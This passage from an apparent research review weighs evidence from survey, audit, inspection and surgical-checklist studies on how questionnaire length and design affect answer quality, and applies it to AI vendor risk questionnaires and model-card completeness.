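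On scales labelled only at the ends, people in the longest interview chose the last point 19% of the time and the first point 14% of the time, compared with 15% and 10% in the short interview. They chose midpoints less often. They were no more likely to repeat one rating throughout, and they didn't agree with more statements or say "don't know" significantly more often. Roberts and colleagues had expected longer interviews to increase all of these habits.

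The longer interview may not have given worse data. People who choose an end point of the scale may be answering lazily or may hold a strong opinion, and survey researchers still dispute whether choosing the midpoint is lazy. The short-interview group had also agreed to be called a second time, and Roberts and colleagues suspect that some of them had become more polite to the interviewer. Giving the same rating repeatedly was more closely related to having fewer years of education than to the length of the interview.

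### Why the results differ

The experiments asked for different kinds of work, which probably explains a good deal of the disagreement.

| Experiment | Comparison | Main task | Effect on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeong and colleagues | Same sections, up to half an hour later | Recalling and listing | Large losses |
| Peytchev and Peytcheva | Same questions, after 2.7 or 10.2 minutes | Rating own habits | Moderate loss |
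| Roberts and colleagues | 141, 86 or 36 earlier questions | Rating own feelings | More end points, otherwise little change |
| Hanson and colleagues | 274 or 182 questions | Choosing from set answers | No clear loss |
| Sandelin | 205 or 149 questions | Mostly opinions and background facts | No clear loss |

Tiredness may harm answers more when a question takes more effort. A tired person can still tick a box about trust in parliament, but when asked to recall every gift the household made last month, they can stop after the second without anybody noticing. The Austrian count of skipped questions covered only questions with set answers, so it couldn't have detected thinner descriptions. Effort doesn't explain everything, because Peytchev and Peytcheva found a loss even with simple ratings. An experiment that varied both the kind of question and the length of the form would settle the matter,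 but none of the experiments here did so.

The length of the shorter form may also matter. Hanson and colleagues compared a long form with a longer one. If most of the loss in answer quality happens in the first ten minutes, as Peytchev and Peytcheva's result might suggest, both Austrian groups would have been affected equally and the comparison would not have detected it. However, Jeong and colleagues found that answers were still getting worse well after the first hour.

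The long Austrian form seems to have put off about one in nine of the people who would have answered the short one. If each of them would have skipped ten questions on the short form, which is a pessimistic assumption, the remaining people would have averaged about 2.35 skipped questions on it. Their average of 3.38 on the long form would then be an increase of more than 40%. Nobody knows whether the missing people were that careless, but even a small difference in response rates can hide a real loss of quality, and companies that have to answer don't drop out this way.

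Hanson and colleagues suggest that treating their respondents well was a further reason. Every household got five euros in cash with the first letter and the promise of a voucher for 10 or 25 euros. The letters came from research institutes, the questions had few branches, and a leading expert on survey design advised on the materials. On this view, people will tolerate a long survey if it is carefully prepared and run. That seems plausible, but all the Austrian households got this treatment, so the experiment can't show how much it helped.

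The measures also differ in what they can detect. A respondent who gave plausible but false answers to every question would pass most of the Austrian and Swedish checks. Peytchev and Peytcheva used a somewhat better standard, body mass index, although respondents reported their own height and weight. Jeong and colleagues relied on the assumption, reasonable for food purchases, that people who reported more were reporting more accurately.

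### Saying "no" to avoid more questions

Some respondents shorten a questionnaire by giving false answers. Suppose a survey asks "Did you buy any clothes last month?" and follows every "yes" with questions about the price, the shop and who the clothes were for. After a few rounds, people realise that answering "no" avoids the follow-ups. Survey researchers call this *motivated misreporting*. Peytchev and Peytcheva cite several studies in which people said "no" to such questions more often as an interview went on, and even more often when an interviewer returned for a later interview.

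The standard experiment changes the order of the questions. In the *interleaved* version, the follow-ups come straight after each "yes". In the *grouped* version, people answer all the opening questions before any follow-ups, so they can't learn in time that a "yes" leads to more questions. Grouped versions usually get more "yes" answers, but some of these could be false, because a run of yes/no questions might also encourage people to say "yes" without thinking. Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Mechanisms of Misreporting to Filter Questions in Surveys*, checked the answers from a telephone survey against administrative records and found that the grouped version was more accurate, and that the false "no" answers didn't appear on every topic.

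Jeong and colleagues also ran phone surveys of 30 to 40 minutes with people who had already been through several rounds and knew that a "yes" led to follow-up questions. If these people were saying "no" only to save time, they should have done so from the start, and moving a section to the end would have made no difference. Moving it still reduced what they reported, which suggests tiredness. But people also reported fewer things that are hard to forget, such as livestock, and a tired memory doesn't explain that very well. Jeong and colleagues conclude that both tiredness and saying "no" to save time may contribute.

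A risk questionnaire with branches gives vendors a second reason to say "no". If answering "yes" to "Does the system process health data?" leads to twelve more items, a false "no" saves an afternoon of work as well as making the product look safer. Grouping the opening questions won't help much, because a company can usually read the whole form before it starts, and its sales team may remember the form from the last customer. It would probably work better to require some effort for a "no" too, such as stating who checked and what they looked at, but none of the experiments above tested that.

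### Splitting a long form

Survey designers have tried to give each person fewer questions at a time without cutting any from the survey. In a *split questionnaire*, also called a matrix design, each respondent gets a random selection of the modules, and statisticians estimate the missing answers from the ones they have. In a *modular* design, each respondent answers every module, but in separate sittings.

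Peytchev and Peytcheva simulated a split questionnaire with their diet data. They took the group that had answered early, deleted the answers of a random third and filled the gaps with statistical predictions. The resulting averages were off by 0.06 points on the seven-point scale, compared with 0.39 for the group that answered late. The benefit for prediction was much smaller. With the first method of filling gaps, the answers explained 18% of the variation in body mass index, compared with 17% for late answers. A different method raised the 18% to 22%. The test favoured the split questionnaire, because two thirds of its simulated answers were also used as the standard of accuracy. GESIS's *Split Questionnaire Designs as a clever way to make surveys shorter* (2025) adds that the quality of the estimates depends on how designers divide the questions into modules.

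Splitting questionnaires has had disappointing results in the field. Hanson and colleagues report that the European Values Study tried a matrix design in 2017 and got about the same response rate as with the full questionnaire. *Modular Survey Design*, an experiment published in 2020 by Peytchev, Peytcheva and three colleagues, compared a 30-minute survey with two 15-minute parts. Fewer people completed both parts than completed the single survey, and the split did not reduce blank answers or measurement error.

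Andreadis and Kartsounidou (2020), in *The Impact of Splitting a Long Online Questionnaire on Data Quality*, tested a split questionnaire on 1,090 candidates for the Greek parliament in 2015. One group got all 85 questions at once, which took about 50 minutes. The other got nine questions first and the remaining 76 at least two weeks later. In the split group, 41% completed the first part, but only half of those finished the second. As a result, 20.5% of the split group answered everything, compared with 34.5% of the group given the single long form.

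Those who did finish both parts gave slightly better answers. When asked to name the country's most important problems, they wrote 125 characters on average, compared with 84 in the other group. In one of three sections they chose the neutral midpoint less often, 14% of the time instead of 17%. Blanks, rushed answers and repeated ratings didn't differ significantly. It is doubtful that the split caused the gains, since candidates who complete two surveys are probably keener than those who complete one. The second part also went out at a bad time, when Greece was close to leaving the euro.

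A regulator that wants to know what share of 500 suppliers encrypt patient records could give each supplier a third of an AI risk questionnaire and still get a good estimate. A hospital deciding about one supplier can't do that, because the other 499 suppliers' answers don't show whether this one encrypts its records. A modular form, which asks the questions in separate parts over time, would suit the hospital better. Its main weakness in surveys is that people don't come back for the second part, but the hospital can refuse to sign a contract until the supplier completes it.

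### What changes when a company answers

People fill in risk questionnaires at work, where they can stop for lunch, look up a test result or pass a question to a colleague. Refusals and abandoned forms should therefore be much rarer than in surveys, and so should the kind of forgetting that Jeong and colleagues measured in the third hour of an interview. The position of a question should also matter less, because a team can divide the form up and answer the sections in any order. The answers therefore probably won't get steadily worse down the page.

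Vendors can still be short of time, though. If a vendor allows 20 hours for a form, each item gets 15 minutes on an 80-item form and five on a 240-item form. Every answer would be less detailed, including the first, so putting the vital questions at the top wouldn't protect them unless the form also marked them as vital. Written descriptions would probably suffer most, as they did in the surveys, and people in a hurry can paste in text from an earlier form or let software draft it.

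The biggest difference between these survey respondents and AI vendors is that vendors have a stake in the outcome, which should make some problems worse. An Austrian householder gains nothing by hiding their trust in the police, but a vendor can lose a sale by admitting a flaw, so false "no" answers should be more common than in surveys. A vendor that fills in similar forms every month also has plenty of practice at spotting questions that lead to more work. The Greek candidates are the closest match in these experiments, since they too had something to protect. They often left questions blank when they didn't want to share information, such as their campaign budgets. Both groups skipped about 8% of the items in the section with the budget questions, so splitting the form in two didn't make the candidates more forthcoming.

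Longer questionnaires could also make answering on behalf of others a bigger problem. In the household surveys, one person often described the whole family's work, and reported less for members listed later. IFPRI suggests interviewing each member in person or, since that is expensive, letting the respondent consult them. A sales engineer who answers for the security, legal and data teams is in a similar position. Consulting those teams is easy for the first few questions, but a 200-item form could mean contacting a dozen colleagues, which takes longer than guessing.

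## Auditors, inspectors and assessors working from checklists

A sales engineer's guess does little harm if an assessor catches it. Assessors often work from lists too, such as a set of warning signs or a scoring rubric. In some experiments, giving auditors a list of warning signs made them less suspicious of companies that were committing fraud.

### Checklists for finding fraud

In *The Efficacy of a Red Flags Questionnaire for Assessing the Possibility of Fraud*, Pincus (1989) had auditors rate the risk of fraud with or without a long questionnaire of red flags, which are warning signs of fraud. The questionnaire made no significant difference on a case without fraud. On a case with fraud, the auditors who used it rated the risk lower than those who didn't.

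*The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools* (Asare and Wright, 2004) also found that auditors with a standard risk checklist rated the risk of fraud lower than those without one. The 69 auditors assessed a case in which the US markets regulator had taken action over fraud. Those given a standard audit programme, a ready-made list of checks, planned a less effective search for the fraud than those who started from nothing, and were no more willing to consult a fraud specialist. Rating the risk higher didn't lead auditors to plan better checks, but it did make them more willing to consult a specialist. A checklist that lowers ratings may therefore do harm mainly by making auditors less likely to consult one.

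Both experiments compared a list with no list, so they can't show whether a short list would have done better than a long one. Asare and Wright also used only a fraudulent company, so a checklist that lowered every rating, deserved or not, would have given them the same result. Pincus included a case without fraud, which makes that explanation less likely for her questionnaire.

Pincus suggested two explanations. Auditors with the questionnaire may have considered fewer of the relevant facts, or they may have weighed good and neutral signs along with the bad ones, while auditors without it concentrated on what looked wrong. Asare and Wright call for more "strategic reasoning" when the risk is high, which points to another weakness of a standard list: a dishonest manager can read it too and hide whatever is on it.

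In *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, Wood tested an explanation based on that effect. On this account, auditors compare a client with their mental picture of a fraudulent company. A checklist of red flags makes that picture clearer, so they count every fact that doesn't match it as a sign of innocence, even facts irrelevant to fraud.

Wood gave 140 auditors, who averaged about three years' experience, a case about a textbook publisher. In the high-risk version, managers' pay depended on aggressive sales goals and the chief executive's family held four of the seven board seats. Half the auditors also read six irrelevant facts, such as that the company had dropped one of its 11 holidays and that its property tax had fallen. Half filled in a checklist of 19 yes/no red flags. All of them then rated the likelihood of fraud from 0 to 9, and these were the average ratings.

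| Case | Facts shown | With checklist | Without checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Relevant only | 7.00 | 6.07 |
| High risk | Relevant and irrelevant | 6.50 | 6.60 |
| Low risk | Relevant only | 5.58 | 5.61 |
| Low risk | Relevant and irrelevant | 4.82 | 5.37 |

Wood concludes that the checklist impaired judgment, because irrelevant facts lowered the ratings of auditors who used it by 0.63 on average and slightly raised the ratings of the rest. The evidence for that difference is fairly weak (p = 0.04 on a one-tailed test). The averages are also consistent with a milder conclusion, that irrelevant facts removed the checklist's advantage on the high-risk company but didn't leave auditors worse off for using it. When auditors saw only relevant facts about that company, those with the checklist rated it almost a full point higher than those without. When irrelevant facts were added,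 the two groups gave nearly the same rating.

An audit firm mostly wants its staff to tell risky clients from safe ones. When auditors saw only relevant facts, the gap between the high-risk and low-risk ratings was 1.42 points with the checklist and 0.46 without it. When they also saw irrelevant facts, the gap was 1.68 with the checklist and 1.23 without it. The checklist group had the wider gap both times, but groups of 15 to 20 auditors are too small to rule out chance. The results are also evidence against Pincus's idea that a questionnaire makes auditors overlook relevant facts, at least for a list as short as Wood's.

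It is also unclear which red flags belong on the list. Moyes (2007), in *The Differences In Perceived Level Of Fraud-Detecting Effectiveness*, notes that the US auditing standard on fraud named 25 red flags and its replacement named 42. Moyes surveyed internal and external auditors, and the two groups differed significantly on how useful 17 of the 42 were. In an older survey that Moyes cites, audit partners thought only a third of the red flags they considered were significant predictors of fraud.

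*Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors' Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode* (Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier, 2017) cites research in which high management turnover and pay tied to recorded performance did little to predict fraud. Turnover was on Wood's checklist, and performance pay was one of the two facts that made Wood's company "high risk". A higher rating in Wood's experiment therefore shows agreement with the profession's beliefs about fraud, which may be wrong.

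The way auditors combine their answers may matter more than the number of questions. In a 1997 experiment by Eining and colleagues, auditors judged fraud risk with a checklist, a statistical model, an *expert system* (a program that applies specialists' rules) or no help. The group with the expert system did best, and the group with the statistical model did better than the other two. Wood likewise suggests letting software calculate the first rating from the boxes an auditor ticks. Canada's assessment tool already works this way. This keeps an assessor's mood from affecting the score, though the score can still be wrong if the points for each answer are badly chosen.

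### Irrelevant facts and diluted judgments

Psychologists found the dilution effect before accountants did. In *The Dilution Effect*, Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) asked people to predict how much electric shock someone would tolerate, or how many films someone went to see. *A Reexamination of the Dilution of Auditor Misstatement Risk Assessments* (Perry, 2015) reports that people who saw only relevant facts made fairly extreme predictions, and that adding irrelevant facts pulled their predictions back towards the middle. In another test, people judged how likely it was that someone was a child abuser, and their judgments became weaker as they read more irrelevant facts. That test is the closest this research comes to testing length.

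Irrelevant facts should make no difference at all. The weight of a fact is its *likelihood ratio*, which for an AI system is how many times more common the fact is among unsafe systems than among safe ones. The rule for updating a judgment is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose one system in ten is unsafe, and unsafe systems are six times as likely as safe ones to store customers' conversations unencrypted. The odds that a system is unsafe start at 1 to 9. When a vendor admits to storing conversations unencrypted, the odds rise to 6 to 9, or a 40% chance. If the assessor then reads ten more facts that are equally common among safe and unsafe systems, the chance stays at 40%, because each fact has a likelihood ratio of 1.

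People seem to do something closer to averaging. If the unencrypted conversations worry the assessor at 8 out of 10 and each of the other ten facts at 2, the average is about 2.5, and every harmless answer the vendor adds lowers it further.

Psychologists disagree about why this happens. Nisbett and colleagues thought people judge by resemblance, and that irrelevant details make a person look less like the stereotype. Others think the experiments themselves create the effect. In ordinary conversation people mention only what matters, so participants assume the experimenter had a reason for including each fact. Eilifsen and colleagues prefer the first explanation for auditors, who sort relevant from irrelevant evidence every day. But the second could easily apply to a risk questionnaire, because a new assessor has little reason to doubt that every question on an official form matters.

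Hackenbrack (1992, *Implications of Seemingly Irrelevant Evidence in Audit Judgment*) showed that training in auditing doesn't prevent dilution. Auditors rated how much a client's exposure to fraud had changed during a year. Facts that pointed to a change affected their ratings less when mixed with irrelevant working papers. When the relevant facts pointed to greater exposure, irrelevant good or bad news diluted the ratings more than neutral details did.

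Later experiments found that dilution depends on who is judging and under what conditions. Perry describes a 1999 experiment by Shelton in which auditors judged whether a company could stay in business. Irrelevant facts swayed the less experienced auditors but had no significant effect on managers and partners. Wood's auditors without a checklist also showed no dilution, although earlier studies had found it in auditors at their level.

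In a 1997 experiment by Glover, time pressure surprisingly made auditors less affected by irrelevant facts, apparently because they filtered them out. Perry then tested 149 accounting professionals to see whether a heavy workload has the opposite effect. Irrelevant facts lowered their high risk ratings and raised their low ones, but workload made no consistent difference, and neither did showing them an extract from the auditing standards. An assessor who has too little time for a long form might therefore skip the irrelevant parts and judge better, but only if they can recognise those parts and aren't so rushed that they miss relevant facts too.

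The evidence on holding assessors responsible for their ratings is mixed. Glover found that accountability did not affect dilution. In another 1997 experiment, Hoffman and Patton told some auditors that they might have to defend their judgments to experienced colleagues. Those auditors gave higher fraud ratings overall, but irrelevant facts still diluted them. *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence*, by Favere-Marchesi and Pincus, reports that accountability affected both how often dilution occurred among internal auditors and how large it was.

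Eilifsen and colleagues tested different ways for auditors to state fraud risk. They gave 108 graduate accounting students in Norway, 70 of them practising auditors, three warning signs of fraud and then three irrelevant facts. Some estimated the risk as a probability and others as a number of cases. Irrelevant good news lowered the estimates by 25 percentage points in the probability group and by eight in the number-of-cases group. The format made no significant difference when the irrelevant facts were neutral or bad news.

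Dilution may not have made these participants less accurate. Before they read anything irrelevant, the probability group's estimates differed from a calculated benchmark of about 8% by an average of 54 points, so most must have been far too high. The benchmark was probably too low because it left out the three warning signs, but the irrelevant good news may still have moved some estimates closer to the truth. Dilution harms a decision only when the first judgment was about right or not strong enough.

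The result on good news is the worrying one for AI questionnaires, because vendors choose much of what goes into their answers and will naturally mention awards, certificates and satisfied customers. Assessors may also disagree about what is padding. When Eilifsen and colleagues asked seven experienced audit managers to classify 41 fraud-related facts, all seven agreed on only five as signs of fraud.

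### Tired inspectors and auditors with a reason to lie

In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2020) analyzed the records of thousands of food-safety inspections. Inspectors cited fewer violations after they had spent more of the day inspecting. They also cited fewer when a visit was likely to run past their usual finishing time, which seems to reflect a wish to leave on time more than tiredness. Inspectors have to write up each violation they find, much as survey respondents who answer "yes" get more questions.

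Inspectors were also stricter after visiting a place with poor hygiene. Ibanez and Toffel estimate that inspectors would find 11% more violations if this carry-over were twice as strong and the time of day had no effect. Visit times were not random, so kitchens visited late may have differed in ways the statistical adjustments missed. Still, someone checking answer 200 of a risk questionnaire at five o'clock is probably less strict than they were that morning.

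Fatigue looks like a small problem next to the false reporting that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but when the researchers had the emissions measured again, 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit.

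The researchers worked with the regulator to change the audit system for a random half of 473 factories. They assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories responded by polluting less, and the dirtiest ones cut their emissions the most.

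The old system caught roughly one in eight violating factories, and fatigue can't plausibly explain a rate that low. The auditors had to report a measured number rather than choose between vague answers on a long form, and they made the number up. A good risk questionnaire asks for the same sort of evidence. If an AI vendor chooses and pays the assessor, asking for a dated test result may achieve little unless somebody sometimes repeats the test.

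For deliberate lies, incentives almost certainly matter more than length, because cutting a form from 200 questions to 20 gives nobody a new reason to be honest. The Gujarat experiment kept the reporting task the same and introduced several reforms together, so we can't tell from it what a longer or shorter report would have done, or how much each reform contributed. Length probably matters for re-checking, and vendors know that an assessor can re-check a smaller share of a long form. An assessor who can repeat only five tests covers a quarter of a 20-item form and 2% of a 245-item one.

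### The surgical safety checklist

The best-known success for checklists comes from surgery. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports the results of introducing a 19-item list at eight hospitals around the world. The team stops before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room, and confirms details aloud, such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and the count of instruments and sponges. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and major complications from 11% to 7%.

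The study compared each hospital before and after it adopted the list, so other improvements could have contributed. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen and colleagues, 2015) supports part of the result. It randomised the order in which surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals began using the list. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, but the drop in deaths was small enough to be due to chance.

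Ontario then introduced surgical checklists across the province. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the months before and after. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. Ontario may therefore have had a modest reduction in deaths, but not a halving like the one in the first study.

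Ontario's patients were already at lower risk, which left less room for improvement. The hospitals also reported using the checklist in nearly all operations, but that figure may be misleading, because a nurse can tick every box while the surgeon is scrubbing, without anyone stopping to talk. If that happened, the province had good data on whether teams completed the form but hardly any on whether they carried out the checks.

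The surgical evidence supports short checklists that prompt people to act while a problem can still be fixed. A team that finds it has no blood ready can send for some before the operation. Most items on an AI risk form ask for a description of work that somebody finished months ago or never did, and the person answering often can't fix the problems a question reveals. A checklist that an engineer uses in the hour before a new model goes live would be closer to the surgical one.

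### Whether assessors agree with one another

If two assessors score the same system differently, at least one is wrong or the question has no definite answer. A common remedy is to make the rules more detailed. Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, expected more detailed rules to make nursing-home inspections more consistent, but found the opposite.

In 1987 Australia replaced its nursing home rules with 31 broad standards, such as whether a home respects residents' dignity and offers a "homelike environment". The Braithwaites sent an independent nurse into 50 homes alongside the official inspectors, and the two sides did not discuss the standards until both had made their ratings. The agreement between their total scores was 0.93, where 1 is perfect, and they gave the same rating for homelike environment in 88% of homes. The Braithwaites, who at first thought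 nobody could rate these standards consistently, conclude that the Australian ratings were more reliable "by a wide margin" than American ones based on far more detailed rules.

The two countries differ in more than the number of rules, including how much inspectors, homes and courts trust one another. The Australian figures also come from pairs of inspectors within the same state, and the Braithwaites suspect that inspectors from different states would have agreed less. But the study shows that assessors can apply a short list of broad questions consistently if they spend a day looking at what they are assessing. Half of the inspectors' disagreements arose because they had collected different information, and a more precise rule wouldn't have prevented those.

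Assessors of AI systems have agreed with each other less. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, built a system in which a person scores safeguards from 0 (missing) to 3 (strong) and software calculates how feasible each known attack would be. They proved that the same scores always give the same result and that a stronger safeguard never makes an attack look easier. The scores still depend on a person's judgment, so a second assessor rescored 15 safeguards in each of two open-source AI projects, using the same listed files.

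The assessors gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases (60%) and were one level apart in 11 of the other 12. If they had assigned the same mix of scores at random, they would have agreed about 32% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.41. Counting near misses as partial agreement raises it to between 0.58 and 0.73, depending on how much credit a near miss gets.

In half of the 18 matches, both assessors found no sign of a safeguard and gave a zero. In the 21 cases where at least one of them found some sign of a safeguard, they matched only nine times. Huang and colleagues don't expect the disagreements to affect the results much, since most were by a single level. But in seven of the 12 disagreements, one assessor gave a zero and the other didn't, so they disagreed about whether the safeguard existed at all. These disagreements are the most likely to change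 the outcome, because the software treats an attack as fully feasible when any essential defence scores zero.

According to Huang and colleagues, the assessors disagreed most where a document described a safeguard but the project contained no separate file to inspect. The widest gap fits this explanation, since one assessor gave a project's scanning for security flaws a 0 and the other gave it a 2, and a project can easily describe such scanning without enforcing it. The assessors also always agreed on whether a project specified exact versions of the software it relied on, which they could check in a file. Other scores fit less well. The assessors agreed on performance monitoring in both projects, although the evidence was written documentation, and disagreed in both on whether the developers published checksums, which are files. The explanation is plausible, but 30 scores are too few to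 establish it.

When in doubt, the assessors kept the lower score, and they counted missing evidence as a missing safeguard. On the risk questions in Canada's form, by contrast, an unknown answer makes the system look safer. The assessors' stricter rule at least gives developers a reason to produce the evidence.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test of agreement between raters, this time on threats to AI agents that make payments. It lists 48 threats to a payment system designed by Google and scores each for severity. Eight of the threats reached the "High" band in at least one type of deployment. The study then used eight raters to test whether independent experts would place threats in the same bands. Testing bands makes sense because a company is more likely to act on a "High" rating than on the exact score behind it. Even perfect agreement would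 not show that the scoring method ranks the threats correctly.

Agreement was lowest in mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses on eight qualities after a 90-minute session to align their standards. The reliability of a single psychiatrist's ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the qualities, and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. This may be partly a statistical effect, because reliability scores tend to be low when nearly every response gets a similar rating, and one psychiatrist's two harm ratings averaged above 4.7 on a five-point scale.

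Much of the disagreement was real, though. The psychiatrists rated how clearly each response stated the limits of what an AI can do. One gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 and explained in an interview that a response earned a high mark only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI, not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Disagreement was also greatest on some of the most dangerous subjects. Ratings differed from the average by 0.602 points for hallucinations and 0.598 for suicide, compared with 0.461 for ADHD, the lowest of any subject.

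Adding psychiatrists would make the average rating more reliable. Across all eight qualities, one psychiatrist's ratings had a reliability of 0.27 and the average of all three had 0.53, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. By the same formula, it would take nine psychiatrists to reach 0.75. Jafari and colleagues object that averaging would blend incompatible standards into one that no psychiatrist holds. Splitting the question about limits in two would probably work better for that question. Almost anyone can check whether a response contains the reminder, and whoever sets the standard can decide whether the reminder is required. The form would be one item longer and easier to score.

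The form could drop one item, because the psychiatrists' ratings of how severe a harm would be and how likely it was had a correlation of 0.91, so the two items collected nearly the same information. When assessors agree with each other as little as these psychiatrists did, a buyer with a fixed number of hours may learn more from having two people score the same ten important answers than from having one person score twenty.

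## How fully developers complete model cards and system cards

Most studies of real AI documents count which fields developers filled in and don't assess whether the answers are true, because assessors can usually agree on whether an answer is present even when they disagree about how good it is. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) first tried to judge how well developers had described such things as a model's scope. Their raters disagreed too often, so they switched to 22 yes/no questions about whether specific information was present.

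Counts of completed fields are good evidence of where developers leave gaps, but much weaker evidence of whether longer documents contain worse answers, because a field with one vague sentence counts as complete.

### Early counts of model cards

Bhat and colleagues applied their questions to 132 documents. Fifty came from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, 24 from the code-sharing site GitHub, and 28 from companies. For comparison, they added 30 ordinary GitHub descriptions that did not mention model cards.

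For 18 of the 22 questions, fewer than half of the documents had an answer. Developers explained what the model was for in more than half of the documents, but when not to use it in only 32%. They discussed ethics or bias in 35%, and supported the discussion with measurements in fewer than 10%.

Many of the answers developers did give contained very little information. One developer on Hugging Face described the expected input only by calling the model "a Dutch pre-trained BERT model", which doesn't specify whether it works on news, social media or transcribed speech. Nvidia gave a much better answer for PeopleNet, a model that finds people, bags and faces in pictures. It warns that the model has trouble with objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, objects that are more than 20% hidden, and dark scenes. Nvidia's answer is only a few sentences longer, and each of them describes a situation a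 buyer should avoid.

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined a much larger number of model cards. In October 2022, 32,111 of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face had a card. Those models, about 43% of the total, accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used software to search each card for keywords and identify which sections its developer had filled in.

| | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
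|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |
| Average length | 191 words | 521 words |

Longer cards clearly tended to be more complete, but it is less clear how much of the extra text was useful. Among the Limitations sections that developers had filled in, 11.6% contained a disclaimer such as "not intended for production", compared with 89.2% among the 100 most popular cards. The share that discussed the model's own technical or social limits rose less, from 27.2% to 54.0%. The popular cards therefore contained more real information about limits, but also much more text that would fit almost any model.

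Limitations sections appeared in 17.4% of cards, and 27.2% of those sections discussed the model's own limits, so about 5% of all cards did so under that heading. For the top 100, the figure is about 21%. Test scores appeared in 26.9% of the Evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards. Some developers will have put the same information under another heading, so these figures probably understate how many cards included it.

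### An experiment that added fuller cards

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a better card affects how often a model is downloaded. They chose 42 fairly popular models that had no card or a card of at most 100 words, and one of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote new cards averaging about 600 words. They then compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the new cards were added with the downloads of 92 similar models whose cards they did not change.

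Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29% (95% confidence interval about 11% to 48%), while downloads in the comparison group did not change significantly. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, almost exactly as much as in the comparison group.

Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. I don't find this very convincing. They uploaded the two batches a week apart, so the holiday fell in the follow-up period for both batches and for the comparison models. With so few models, chance is at least as good an explanation.

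Even a clear rise in downloads would show only that people prefer models with fuller cards, and a card full of errors might raise downloads just as much. The experiment's most useful finding may be that each card took about 40 minutes. That is hardly enough time to run new safety tests, so much of what developers had left out must have been easy to find or write. Developers seem to have left descriptive fields, at least, blank more because they were a low priority than because they were hard to fill in.

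### Why popular models have longer cards

*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also found that more popular models tend to have longer cards. It analysed 66,909 Hugging Face models with at least two likes each, using data collected in February 2026, and compared the top 10% with the bottom 80%. When models were ranked by downloads, the median card length was 451 words in the top group and 234 in the bottom group. When they were ranked by likes, the medians were 483 and 240. Card length was also the most important feature in the statistical model that best predicted popularity.

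The two groups still overlap a great deal. The researchers measured the difference with Cliff's delta, which is

δ = P(popular card is longer) − P(unpopular card is longer)

for one card drawn at random from each group. It came to about 0.30 for both downloads and likes. Ignoring ties, this means that the popular model has the longer card about 65% of the time, when a coin toss would give 50%.

Wu and colleagues also read 18 popular cards by hand. These averaged 1,129 words and were longer than typical popular cards, with a median more than twice that of the popular group as a whole. Seventeen of the 18 contained example code and 16 linked to a paper. A keyword search found something about intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in only 12, so the other six apparently had nothing on any of those subjects. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of length can't distinguish a card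 that explains a model's limits from one that is merely long.

These findings don't show that length improves a card, and Wu and colleagues don't claim that it does. A company with a large staff can train a better model, promote it and pay someone to write the documentation. Popularity can also lengthen a card, because more users ask questions that the developer then answers on the page. Length may also not be the cause when a long card is vague. Its developers may have had more to hide or more lawyers, and they might have written a vague card even if it were short.

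Some cards are short for a good reason. Among the models with few likes, 31% were *quantized*, or compressed to make them smaller or faster, compared with 15% of the popular ones. Someone who uploads a compressed copy of a famous model can reasonably refer readers to the original card, though they should still explain what the compression changed.

Bhat and colleagues found no significant difference in coverage between models in Hugging Face's top 100 and models ranked 101 to 370. This doesn't contradict the larger studies that found a link with popularity, because all of these models were popular and the sample was only 50 cards. But it suggests that popularity is a poor guide to which of two well-known models has the better documentation.

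### What a completeness score measures

Model documentation on Hugging Face still has gaps. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. For every model, a program gathered what the developer had published into an *AI bill of materials*, a machine-readable list of a model's components, licence, data and known limits. All the required fields were complete, but fields on limitations, responsible use and environmental impact were often empty or lacked detail.

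The required fields mainly identify the model, and a program can probably fill most of them without the developer's help, so completing them adds little information about the system. If a platform also required a "limitations" field, developers would write more there, but they could satisfy the rule with "may contain biases".

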